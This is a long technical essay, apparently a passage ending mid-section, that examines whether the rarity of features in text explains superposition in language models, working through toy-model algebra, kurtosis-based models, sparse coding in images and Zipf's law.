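# Does the sparsity of features in language explain superposition in language models?

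## The argument and its terms

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, superposition means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions to represent them in. A common explanation for superposition in language models is that most of the properties a model could usefully track are absent from most of any text. It is unsettled whether this rarity explains superposition in trained models, and the explanation has more steps than its usual one-sentence version includes.

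A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tokens that refer to Martin Luther King. Most tokens do not, but when one does, that fact is useful for predicting what comes next. The same is true of an enormous number of other people, places and topics. The paper also notes that language models hold information even about people with a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million.

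If a layer of the model describes each token with 4,000 numbers and each property has its own number, the layer can represent only 4,000 properties, and the number for King will almost always be zero. Letting properties share numbers seems to make room for more of them with little interference, since two properties that rarely occur together will rarely interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained small "toy" networks to compress a list of artificial features through a narrow layer, and these networks did share dimensions once the features were rare enough.

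Later writers often apply the result directly to real models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, states as fact that superposition "arises because natural data distributions are sparse". The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously says that reliable storage of the extra features depends on sparsity and some tolerance for error.

### Features, neurons and directions

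A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this token is in French". No definition satisfies everyone, and Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of the features "cat" and "car". The second counts only concepts that people understand, but a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. They settled loosely on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

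How sparse language looks depends on how we define its features. A variable that records which language a token is in has a value on every token. If we split that variable into a yes-or-no feature for each language, most of those features are sparse on the same text. In a mostly English corpus, for example, the feature for French is "no" on nearly every token.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token's vector separately. Both read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that this vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons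 as the vector has dimensions.

In the strict sense, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose activation function acts on each coordinate separately, as the ReLU does by replacing negative numbers with zero. Such a function gives the coordinates of an MLP layer a special status, which can encourage features to align with them. The residual stream has no built-in special coordinates, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It therefore has no neurons in this sense, but it can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

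Counting features against dimensions presupposes the linear representation hypothesis: features correspond to directions in activation space, and an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of them,

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i on this input, wᵢ is its direction, n is the number of features, and each vector has m coordinates. A feature may be a complicated function of the text, but the step from feature values to activations is linear. One reason to expect this format is that the next layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron there can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. The hypothesis has exceptions. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the months of the year lie on a circle in some models.

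An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with m. The superposition hypothesis, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, state it, is that networks use those almost-orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Overlap has a price. Reading feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ gives

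⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ,

and the sum on the right is interference from other features. A term in it vanishes whenever its feature is inactive. That is the whole reason sparsity enters the story.

Superposition requires more than overlapping directions, since a plane can contain a thousand directions without a thousand values being recoverable from it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) therefore require that each direction in a set of features overlap with at least one other, and that a single decoder recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, but also count recoverable features per dimension, because a set with no more features than dimensions can satisfy the definition. The argument from sparsity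 concerns sets with more than one recoverable feature per dimension, and "superposition" refers to that case from here on.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Shi and colleagues use a two-neuron example to show that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition.

Store feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each neuron holds one feature. Then rotate both directions by 45 degrees, which gives w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. The two neurons now take the values

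h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Each neuron responds to both features, so it would look polysemantic. But w₁ and w₂ are still orthogonal, so x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 recovers feature 1 exactly, whether the features are rare or common and whether they occur alone or together. The two features fit in two dimensions without interference, but a third would interfere with at least one of them, because no direction in the plane is orthogonal to both.

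Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can take part in representing every input even if the layer represents no more features than it has dimensions. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, says a rotated code is "distributed" only in a trivial sense, since the geometry has not changed.

With an activation function, the rotation can lose information. If a ReLU acted on these two neurons, it would set the negative value of h₁ to zero when only feature 2 is active, and both features together could then produce the same output as a stronger activation of feature 2 alone. This favors features that align with neurons in an MLP layer, but doesn't guarantee alignment.

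Conversely, superposition in an MLP layer entails polysemantic neurons. If a layer linearly represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron has to serve more than one of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pigeonhole argument. But counting polysemantic neurons does not establish how many features the layer represents.

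### Three quantities called sparsity

In the toy-model literature, sparsity usually means the probability S that a given feature is inactive on an input. The probability that the feature is active is p = 1 − S, which is tiny for a feature such as "refers to Martin Luther King".

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, instead measures sparsity by k, the number of features active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that under this convention a sparser vector has a smaller "sparsity", whereas S rises as features become rarer.

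If all n features are equally frequent, the average of k is np, so a small p does not by itself keep k small. If each feature is active on one token in a thousand, a model with 20,000 features has about 20 active on an average token. With 20 million features the average is 20,000, which is five times the number of dimensions in a 4,000-dimensional layer, even though each feature is as rare as before. Olah writes that superposition becomes possible if combinations of many features are rare, which is a condition on k.

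A colour example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows why the number of features active at once matters. Red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If a colour mixes at most two of them, in non-negative amounts, its point in the plane determines the mixture. If it can mix all three, equal amounts cancel to zero, so a dark red and a pale salmon can land on the same point.

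The theorems also distinguish a limit on the average number of active features from a limit on the maximum. Suppose n features are represented in m dimensions, and each is active independently with the same probability. If their directions are suitably spread, a simple ReLU readout identifies the active set with high probability for average counts up to the order of m/log n. If the readout must instead succeed on *every* combination of up to k features, success is guaranteed only for k up to the order of √m. For 4,096 dimensions, √m is 64. The second guarantee is lower because it must cover unlucky combinations that independent features seldom produce.

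The sparsity of neurons, or how few of them fire, is different from the sparsity of features. A neuron that responds to 100 features, each independently active on one token in a thousand, fires on nearly 10 per cent of tokens, about a hundred times as often as any one of those features is active. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between the sparsity of neurons and the sparsity of features. The argument about language uses only p and k, so neither can be measured by counting silent neurons.

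### The inference, link by link

The argument assumes that useful features outnumber dimensions, a premise separate from sparsity. Otherwise, each feature could have its own dimension, and the model would gain nothing by making features share. Elhage and colleagues built this premise into their artificial data, along with sparsity and unequal importance. Ivanitskiy and colleagues state the assumption as an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. The premise is plausible for a model of all written text. If we grant it, the inference has four steps.

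1. *Features of text are rarely active.* The King example supports this, but an example chosen for its rarity cannot establish the general claim. Counts over real text could break the link, if they showed that a large share of the features useful for prediction (grammatical ones, say) are active on a sizeable fraction of tokens. The result would depend on which features one counts.

2. *Real layers therefore lie in the toy model's sparse regime.* This moves from text to activations. A model may keep a feature active long after the word that triggered it, so that "this passage is about King" stays on for a whole article. Measurements inside models could break the link by finding too many features active at once for the available dimensions. So could evidence that real features lack some other property of the toy data; Prieto and colleagues argue that realistic features are not sparse and uncorrelated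 in the way most toy studies assume. Such evidence is hard to get, because the features of a trained network are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them.

3. *Networks trained in that regime share dimensions.* Here the evidence comes from training runs, and so would any counterexample: a network that receives sparse features and still does not share. Elhage and colleagues already describe one way to produce this. Adding a penalty on hidden activations to the toy model's training objective removes superposition, at the price of a higher loss. Rarity makes sharing worthwhile under some training objectives and not under others, so the link needs support from objectives and architectures closer to those of language models.

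4. *Real neurons should therefore carry many features.* Direct inspection bears on this, and it could fail if most neurons turned out to respond to one thing each. Finding mixed neurons is weaker support than it seems, since the rotated code has them too. One would also have to show that the features outnumber the neurons. A crowded residual stream does not settle the matter for an MLP layer, which typically has four times as many dimensions to offer.

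If a step in the argument is false, language models could still have superposition. Their features might share dimensions for some reason other than the sparsity of language.

Elhage and colleagues never presented the chain as established. They wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from models this simple. Their intuition was that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would carry over, but they were much less sure of the geometric patterns and the learning dynamics. The best validation they could offer was that the toy model's predictions agreed with what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons, which is a fairly loose check on the last link. They listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate how feature sparsity is distributed in a real model. They considered this, together with feature importance, the most important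 thing to know if one takes the toy models seriously.

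## Why sparse features make sharing dimensions pay in the toy model

The claim that networks share dimensions when features are rare rests mainly on the toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained. The model is small enough that simple algebra explains most of what it learned. The algebra also shows that rarity alone is not enough, because sharing dimensions never helps an otherwise identical linear network, however rare the features are.

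### The network and what it learned

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i has the value xᵢ, which is zero with probability S and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice, and Elhage and colleagues note that an exponential or a power law would also have been natural. The network squeezes the n numbers into m and then tries to rebuild them:

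h = Wx,

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ projects it onto every feature's direction, so the output for feature i starts as the projection ⟨wᵢ, h⟩, interference included. The network then adds a bias bᵢ and replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

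where the outer sum runs over inputs and the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts. A second network without the ReLU serves as a linear comparison. After training, the length of wᵢ shows whether the network represents feature i: it is close to 1 if so and close to 0 if not.

The smallest demonstration has five features of different importance and two dimensions. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At S = 0.8, it represents four features as two pairs of exactly opposite directions. At S = 0.9, it represents all five as the corners of a pentagon.

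Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with n = 20 features and m = 5 dimensions, making each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before it. The linear network learned the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU network did the same on dense inputs, but as sparsity rose it began to represent extra features in antipodal pairs. Sharing started among the less important features and gradually spread to the most important ones. At high sparsity every feature shared dimensions, some directions overlapped positively, and the biases turned negative. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave results that looked like a rescaled version of these.

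A further experiment used n = 400 and m = 30 and made all features equally important. The number of dimensions per represented feature fell as S rose, but not smoothly. It stayed near 1, then lingered near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, where 30 dimensions hold about 60 features in antipodal pairs. To see what each feature received, Elhage and colleagues computed its fraction of a dimension,

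Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

which is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and 1/2 for a member of an antipodal pair of equal length. The values clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The growth in the number of features is the sturdier result. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equal importance and separates three regimes: no superposition, partial representation (more features than dimensions, with some still dropped) and full representation of all n.

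Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, replicated the basic results in comments published with the original paper, so there is little doubt about what this network does.

### Why a linear network never gains

Sparse features seldom interfere with each other, so sharing dimensions adds little error. This is also true in the linear network, but that network never benefits from sharing, so rare interference alone can't explain why sharing helps.

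Suppose that the features are independent and equally frequent, and let the biases absorb the averages. If feature i departs from its average by some amount, the linear network reproduces ‖wᵢ‖² times that departure in output i, where it should reproduce all of it. It also adds ⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩ times the departure to every other output j, where it should add nothing. The expected loss is therefore

L = σ² [ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩² ],

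where σ² is the variance of one feature. Elhage and colleagues, who adapted the formula from earlier work on linear networks, call the two sums feature benefit and interference. The first falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap.

Sparsity appears only in σ², which multiplies both sums. If features become a hundred times rarer, the loss from interference and the loss from leaving features out both fall by the same factor, roughly a hundred, so the best W is the same at every sparsity.

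Overlap also does not improve the best W. When all features are equally important, the bracket is the squared distance between WᵀW and the n × n identity matrix. WᵀW has rank at most m, so this squared distance is at least n − m. A network reaches that minimum by giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest. Spreading n shorter vectors evenly through the space can only match it. When features differ in importance, the same argument shows that keeping the m most important ones is optimal.

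*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) finds a similar tie in a variant of the toy model with no bias and with values symmetric about zero. A linear network and a network that keeps its features apart have optimal losses of the same order, both proportional to p.

### What the ReLU and the bias remove

To see what changes with a ReLU, group the inputs by how many features are active. Writing p = 1 − S, the loss becomes

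L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ collects the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. As p approaches zero with n fixed, L₀ and L₁ dominate. L₀ concerns the empty input, and it only penalises positive biases, since those would make the network report features that are absent.

L₁ is where sharing becomes attractive. If the single active feature has its maximum value of 1, the loss is

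Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(⟨wⱼ, wᵢ⟩ + bⱼ)².

These are again benefit and interference, but the interference is now inside a ReLU. When the directions for features i and j have a negative inner product, an active feature i pushes output j below zero, and the ReLU returns it to zero, which is the correct output when feature j is absent. A negative inner product therefore adds no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. Antipodal pairs benefit from this, as do three directions at 120 degrees to each other, whose inner products are all −1/2.

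At most 2m directions in an m-dimensional space can avoid positive overlap, and m antipodal pairs reach that number. This probably explains why the network in the n = 400 experiment lingered at half a dimension per feature. To store more than 2m features, it must allow some positive overlap and use negative biases to suppress the resulting interference.

In the pentagon, the bias can remove false readings, but it also distorts true ones. With directions of length 1, a fully active feature gives its two neighbours false readings of 0.31 and the two features on the far side −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false readings too, but it would lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Making the vectors about 20 per cent longer and setting the bias to −0.45 restores the full reading and keeps the neighbours at zero. However, a feature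 active at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5, and one below 0.31 would read zero. Training has to balance these errors against each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that across several versions of the toy model, the learned biases are roughly the same small negative number for every feature.

Neither device repairs every error when several features are active. Interference from another active feature distorts an output that should be positive, because that output can't be cut to zero, and several small overlaps can add up to a false reading that exceeds the bias. These errors require at least two active features. If features are independent, a given pair is active together with probability p², whereas dropping a feature causes an error with probability p. Sparsity favours sharing in the ReLU network because p² shrinks faster than p as features become rarer. In the linear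 network, a single active feature is enough to cause interference, so both kinds of error shrink at the same rate.

L₀ and L₁ dominate only if np, the average number of active features, is small. With p = 0.01, about 98 per cent of inputs have at most one active feature when there are 20 features, but only 9 per cent do when there are 400. Sharing dimensions can still reduce the loss in the larger network if each feature overlaps with only a few others. In an antipodal pair, for instance, only a feature's partner can interfere with its reading, however many other features are active. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained networks often arrange features in small groups of this kind, with no interference between groups.

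### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case exactly. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single number, h, to store them both.

The network can keep the first feature and always output 0 for the second. This is wrong by 1 whenever the second feature is active, so the expected squared error is p. Alternatively, it can store the features as opposites, with h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If neither feature is active, h is 0. If only the first is active, h is 1, and if only the second is active, h is −1. All three cases decode correctly. When both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and both outputs are 0. This makes two errors of size 1 with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p².

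Storing both features gives a lower loss when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2. This comparison assumes that the network outputs zero for a feature it drops, but Shi and colleagues point out that always outputting the feature's mean, p, does better. That reduces the loss for the dropped feature from p to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to p = 1/3.

| Probability of being active, p | Keep one, report the other as 0 | Keep one, report the other as its mean | Store both as opposites |
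|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

At p = 0.01, dropping a feature adds about fifty times as much loss as sharing a dimension. The ratio of the two losses, p to 2p², is 1/(2p), so the advantage of sharing grows as p falls.

If we replace the ReLU readout with the best linear one, the advantage of sharing a dimension disappears. Shi and colleagues show that this linear readout of h explains exactly half the variance of each feature, whatever the value of p. The unexplained variance totals p(1 − p), the same error as keeping one feature and reporting the other as its mean. The ReLU readout explains about 99 per cent of each feature's variance at p = 0.01.

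The break-even point also depends on the values that features take when active. If these are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy model, two active features rarely cancel completely, and the stronger one can be partly recovered. The same calculation gives a loss of p²/3 for storing both as opposites and p/3 − p²/4 for keeping one, with break-even at p = 4/7. Because the break-even point depends on the assumed values, a measured p for real features should not be compared with a half or a third. For other distributions of values, the loss is still of order p² when both features are stored and of order p when only one is kept.

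### The phase diagram

Importance matters as well as sparsity. Let the first of the two on-off features have importance 1 and the second have a smaller importance I. Dropping the second costs I·p(1 − p). Storing both as opposites costs (1 + I)p², because each collision also ruins the reading of the more important feature. Sharing wins when

p < I/(1 + 2I).

For equally important features, this again gives a break-even of 1/3. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth storing only if it is active less than one time in twelve. If it is ten times more important, the network does best to drop the first feature unless p is below one in twelve.

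Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks at each setting, and discarded the one with the highest loss. The map has three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features as opposites. The region where features share the dimension widens as they become rarer. Calculating and comparing the losses of the three arrangements gave a similar map. In that calculation, the best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss of one falls below that of another, so they called this a phase change.

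With three features in two dimensions, if one feature is important enough, the best arrangement can be to give it its own dimension and store the other two in opposite directions along the remaining one. An important feature can therefore cause other features to share a dimension.

This comparison of fixed arrangements simplifies the boundaries. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without biases, and Elhage and colleagues published his result with their paper. He found a fourth outcome when both features are common and important. The two directions nearly coincide, and the network outputs something close to the average of the two features for both, which is a reasonable guess if both are usually active. Overlapping directions can therefore appear on dense data, but this is not superposition in the sense used here, because the network has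 merged the features and cannot recover them separately. McGrath also found that some settings have two competing minima, so training may not reach the better one. As Shi and colleagues stress, the trained maps show where training ended, which need not be the optimum.

### Kurtosis instead of rarity

The Redwood Research replication found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) then studied a model they could solve, where the condition for sharing dimensions is not stated in terms of how rare features are.

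Their network computes something instead of rebuilding its input. The target is a single number, a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has fewer squaring units than there are features. It computes h = Wx, squares each of the m entries, adds them up and adds a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and can be negative. The expected loss is

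(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where κ is the average of xᵢ⁴. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this fourth moment is the kurtosis, which is large when most of the variance comes from occasional extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

One sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the other measures overlap between features. Only the first depends on the kurtosis κ. Overlap makes the network respond to products such as x₁x₂, which do not occur in the target, and for independent features of variance 1 the size of that error does not depend on κ. Raising κ therefore increases the error from neglecting a feature but not the error from overlap.

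With two features of importance 1 and one dimension (m = 1), sharing the dimension equally gives a lower loss than giving it to one feature exactly when κ > 3. Giving it to one feature leaves a loss of κ − 1. If the features share it equally, the best common length satisfies ‖w‖² = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and the loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is lower than κ − 1 exactly when κ + 1 > 4.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of features and dimensions. They treat each feature's fraction of a dimension (the quantity Dᵢ above, which they call capacity) as a resource, of which the network has at most m in total to divide among the features. When κ is above 3, each additional slice of a dimension reduces a feature's loss by less than the previous slice did, so splitting a dimension among several features can give a lower total loss than giving it all to one. When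 κ is below 3, each slice reduces the loss by more than the last, and the total loss is lowest when the most important features get whole dimensions and the rest get nothing. At exactly 3, every slice of a dimension reduces a given feature's loss by the same amount, and if the features are equally important, any division that uses the full capacity does equally well.

Even above the threshold, only features of intermediate importance share dimensions. The most important features still get a whole dimension each, and the least important get none. The upper limit of the intermediate range is (κ − 1)/2 times its lower limit, so the range has zero width at κ = 3 and widens as κ increases.

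Sparsity matters here because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values have mean zero, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of those values divided by p. If the active values are uniform on an interval centred on zero, the feature's kurtosis is κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and the band of features that share dimensions spans an almost ninetyfold range of importance.

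Since no variable has a kurtosis below 1, every such feature that is active less than a third of the time passes the threshold. Rarity is therefore sufficient in this model, but not necessary. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, is almost never exactly zero, so its p is 1. Sharing is still worthwhile because its kurtosis is 6. A normally distributed feature is active just as often but does not qualify. If real features resembled the Laplace example, counting how often they are zero would miss some cases where sharing is worthwhile.

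The threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic task, so we shouldn't expect the same number in a language model. The general pattern seems more robust. Scherlis and colleagues trained both their network and the original reconstruction network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in language models). In their own network, every activation gave an abrupt all-or-nothing transition at mild sparsity and a region of sharing at high sparsity. The extent of sharing varied more. With six features in three dimensions, the original network shared dimensions even for a feature orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in their network.

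### What the result assumes

The derivation of these results relies on assumptions about the data and the task. The important ones are that features are independent, equally frequent and non-negative, that the experimenter knows what they are, and that the network is trained to reconstruct them.

The probability of a collision is p² because the features are independent. If two on-off features always occurred together, storing them as opposites would fail with probability p, and the expected loss would be 2p, more than the loss from dropping one of them. If they never occurred together, storing them as opposites would cause no loss at any p.

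When all features are equally frequent, a single number S can describe the whole dataset. In one test with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest turned the pentagon into two antipodal pairs and left the rarer feature out. So the network can also drop a feature when it becomes rarer, because representing it does less to reduce the loss. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives the loss when one feature is active and each feature has its own frequency, but reports no solution for the best W and b.

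The ReLU mechanism needs feature values to be non-negative because it uses the sign of a reading to tell a real feature from interference. If features could be negative, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 would produce the same h in an antipodal pair, and no readout could tell them apart. Features with signed values can still share dimensions under other activation functions and tasks, as the quadratic model shows, but the explanation that negative interference causes no error no longer applies. Features such as "this token is in French" fit the non-negativity assumption well. It is less clear whether a property that runs between two opposites does, unless the model represents the two ends separately.

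Because the toy model's data is synthetic, each input coordinate is a feature by definition, and the experimenter chooses how sparse it is. Researchers studying a language model have no list of its features and no setting for their sparsity.

The assumption that the model is trained to reconstruct its features may be the one furthest from real training. The toy loss scores every feature on every input, including absent ones, with importances fixed in advance. A language model's loss scores its prediction of the next token, so an error in a feature matters only if it changes that prediction. The amount of sharing is sensitive to the choice of loss. The LessWrong forum post *alternative models of superposition* describes a version of the toy model that scores only the active features, and in that version dozens of features fit into two dimensions. The loss no longer penalises false readings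 for absent features, which removes most of the interference term. The post reports roughly 30 hours of work and low confidence in its findings, but the algebra suggests an effect in the same direction. Squared error over all the features is also only one way to penalise interference, and a network that has to compute with its features, as later layers of a language model do, may tolerate much less of it.

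## Why most features are absent from most tokens of text

The claim that the features of text are sparse needs its own support, and Elhage and colleagues give only a little. They offer a few examples, such as that most tokens are not part of a clause describing music, and cite earlier work on images. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, call sparsity "a natural assumption" before they try to measure it.

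### Sparse coding in images

The earlier work is by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who wanted to explain why cells in the first stage of the visual cortex respond to small edges at particular positions and angles. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, describe an image patch as a weighted sum of basic patterns,

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y).

This has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with patterns φᵢ in place of directions and coefficients aᵢ in place of feature values. They searched for patterns that keep both the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the coefficients low, so that as few coefficients as possible account for most of each image. From 12-by-12-pixel patches, the search produced 144 patterns, most of them small oriented edges like those that the cortical cells respond to. Principal component analysis does not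 find such patterns, because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, and a line or an edge involves at least three points.

Olshausen and Field conclude that natural images have sparse structure, so that any one image can be represented with a few descriptors from a much larger set. By "sparse" they mean that each coefficient's distribution has a sharp peak around zero and heavy tails. This is closer to the high kurtosis in Scherlis and colleagues' model than to S in the toy model.

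A patch of 12 by 12 pixels has 144 dimensions, so these 144 patterns did not outnumber the dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), the paper that Elhage and colleagues cite, studies the case where there are more patterns than dimensions. The patterns then overlap, and a sparse code has to select only those needed to represent a given image, which makes the code slightly nonlinear.

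The sparsity depends on the choice of patterns. The same photographs are not sparse when described pixel by pixel, since nearly every pixel has some brightness. Olshausen and Field found a sparse description because they searched for one, and they showed that natural images allow it. By analogy, this suggests at most that text allows one too.

### Names, topics and exclusive categories

Text is sparse partly because many features exclude one another. A token is normally in one language and has one part of speech, and if it refers to a person, it usually refers to just one. When features are mutually exclusive, their frequencies add up to at most 1, so no more than 10,000 of them can each be active on at least one token in 10,000. If a corpus mentions a million people, at least 990,000 of them must each be mentioned on fewer than one token in 10,000.

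The arithmetic does much less for small categories. With a dozen parts of speech, the average one is active on one token in twelve.

Mutual exclusivity doesn't explain why topics are rare, because topics can coincide, and a sentence can be about music, Germany and money at once. Topics are rare because people write about many things and any one passage is about only a few of them. This is an empirical claim, though hardly anyone would dispute it. The examples in the toy-model paper include both kinds of feature, since Martin Luther King is one value of an exclusive category and music is a topic.

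### Zipf's law

Words are the easiest features to count, because everyone agrees on when a feature like "this token is the word *guitar*" is active, and exactly one such feature is active on each token. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third occurs a third as often, and so on.

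Take a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The word at rank r has frequency C/r, and the frequencies have to add up to 1, so

C = 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000) ≈ 1/11.4 ≈ 0.088.

The top word therefore accounts for about 8.8 per cent of tokens. For every word after rank 877, C/r is below 0.0001, so the word makes up less than one token in 10,000. These 49,123 words are 98 per cent of the vocabulary.

| Rank | Occurs once in about | Share of all tokens taken by words up to this rank |
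|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 tokens | 9% |
| 10 | 114 tokens | 26% |
| 100 | 1,140 tokens | 46% |
| 1,000 | 11,400 tokens | 66% |
| 10,000 | 114,000 tokens | 86% |
| 50,000 | 570,000 tokens | 100% |

Words would be sparse even without Zipf's law, which people often cite as the reason. If all 50,000 words were equally common, each would occur once in 50,000 tokens. Zipf's law makes the frequencies unequal, so a few hundred words are very common and the word in the middle of the ranking occurs only once in 285,000 tokens. The toy model's standard experiments, by contrast, give every feature the same frequency.

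Real corpora follow the law only roughly. In the collection examined in *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, "the" occurs almost 70,000 times and "of" just over 36,000 times, close to the predicted ratio of two to one. A straight line fitted to the top 1,000 words on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.98, close to the predicted −1. But the top 1,000 words are only 2 per cent of the vocabulary in the example above. *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words* (Williams, Lessard and colleagues, 2014) reports that the law holds for words over at most three to four orders of magnitude before the scaling clearly breaks, whereas the example spans nearly five. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) also finds reliable structure in word frequencies that the law leaves out.

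These departures change the figures in the table but not the main result. The 98 per cent figure depends on Zipf's law, but at least 80 per cent of any 50,000-word vocabulary must be rarer than one token in 10,000, because each token can be only one word.

Words may be a poor guide to how sparse features are. Only one word is active per token, but the token "Noriega" can at once be a proper noun, a surname, the subject of its sentence, part of a news report and a reference to a Panamanian leader. A feature that covers many words is also active as often as all of those words combined. If the 100 most common words in the example were all function words such as "the" and "of", the feature "is a function word" would be active on at least 46 per cent of tokens.

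### Properties with a value on every token

Some useful properties are present at every token. Every token has a position in the text and a grammatical role. Its document has a language and a level of formality, and the passage around it has a sentiment, even if neutral. These properties help with prediction nearly everywhere. For instance, a French sentence usually continues in French, and a legal contract rarely turns into slang.

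Features that are active on most tokens are compatible with the claim that *most* features are sparse, because there may not be many of them. If fifty such features each took up one dimension of a 4,000-dimensional layer, 3,950 dimensions would remain. But they add a lot to the number of features active at once. A feature that is always on adds as much to that number, on average, as 10,000 features that are each active on one token in 10,000.

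A study can also easily remove dense features by accident. Prieto and colleagues built a dataset whose features are words from real text, after discarding prepositions and common "stop-words". They did this because the words they kept, such as "sun", "code" and "January", often match features that researchers find in language models. But "the" and "of" are the densest word features, so the data is sparser than the text it came from.

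Their choice of unit has the opposite effect. A word counts as present if it appears anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. This is much more likely than the word appearing at a given token, so the measured frequencies are higher than per-token frequencies would be.

### Rare in the corpus, constant in one document

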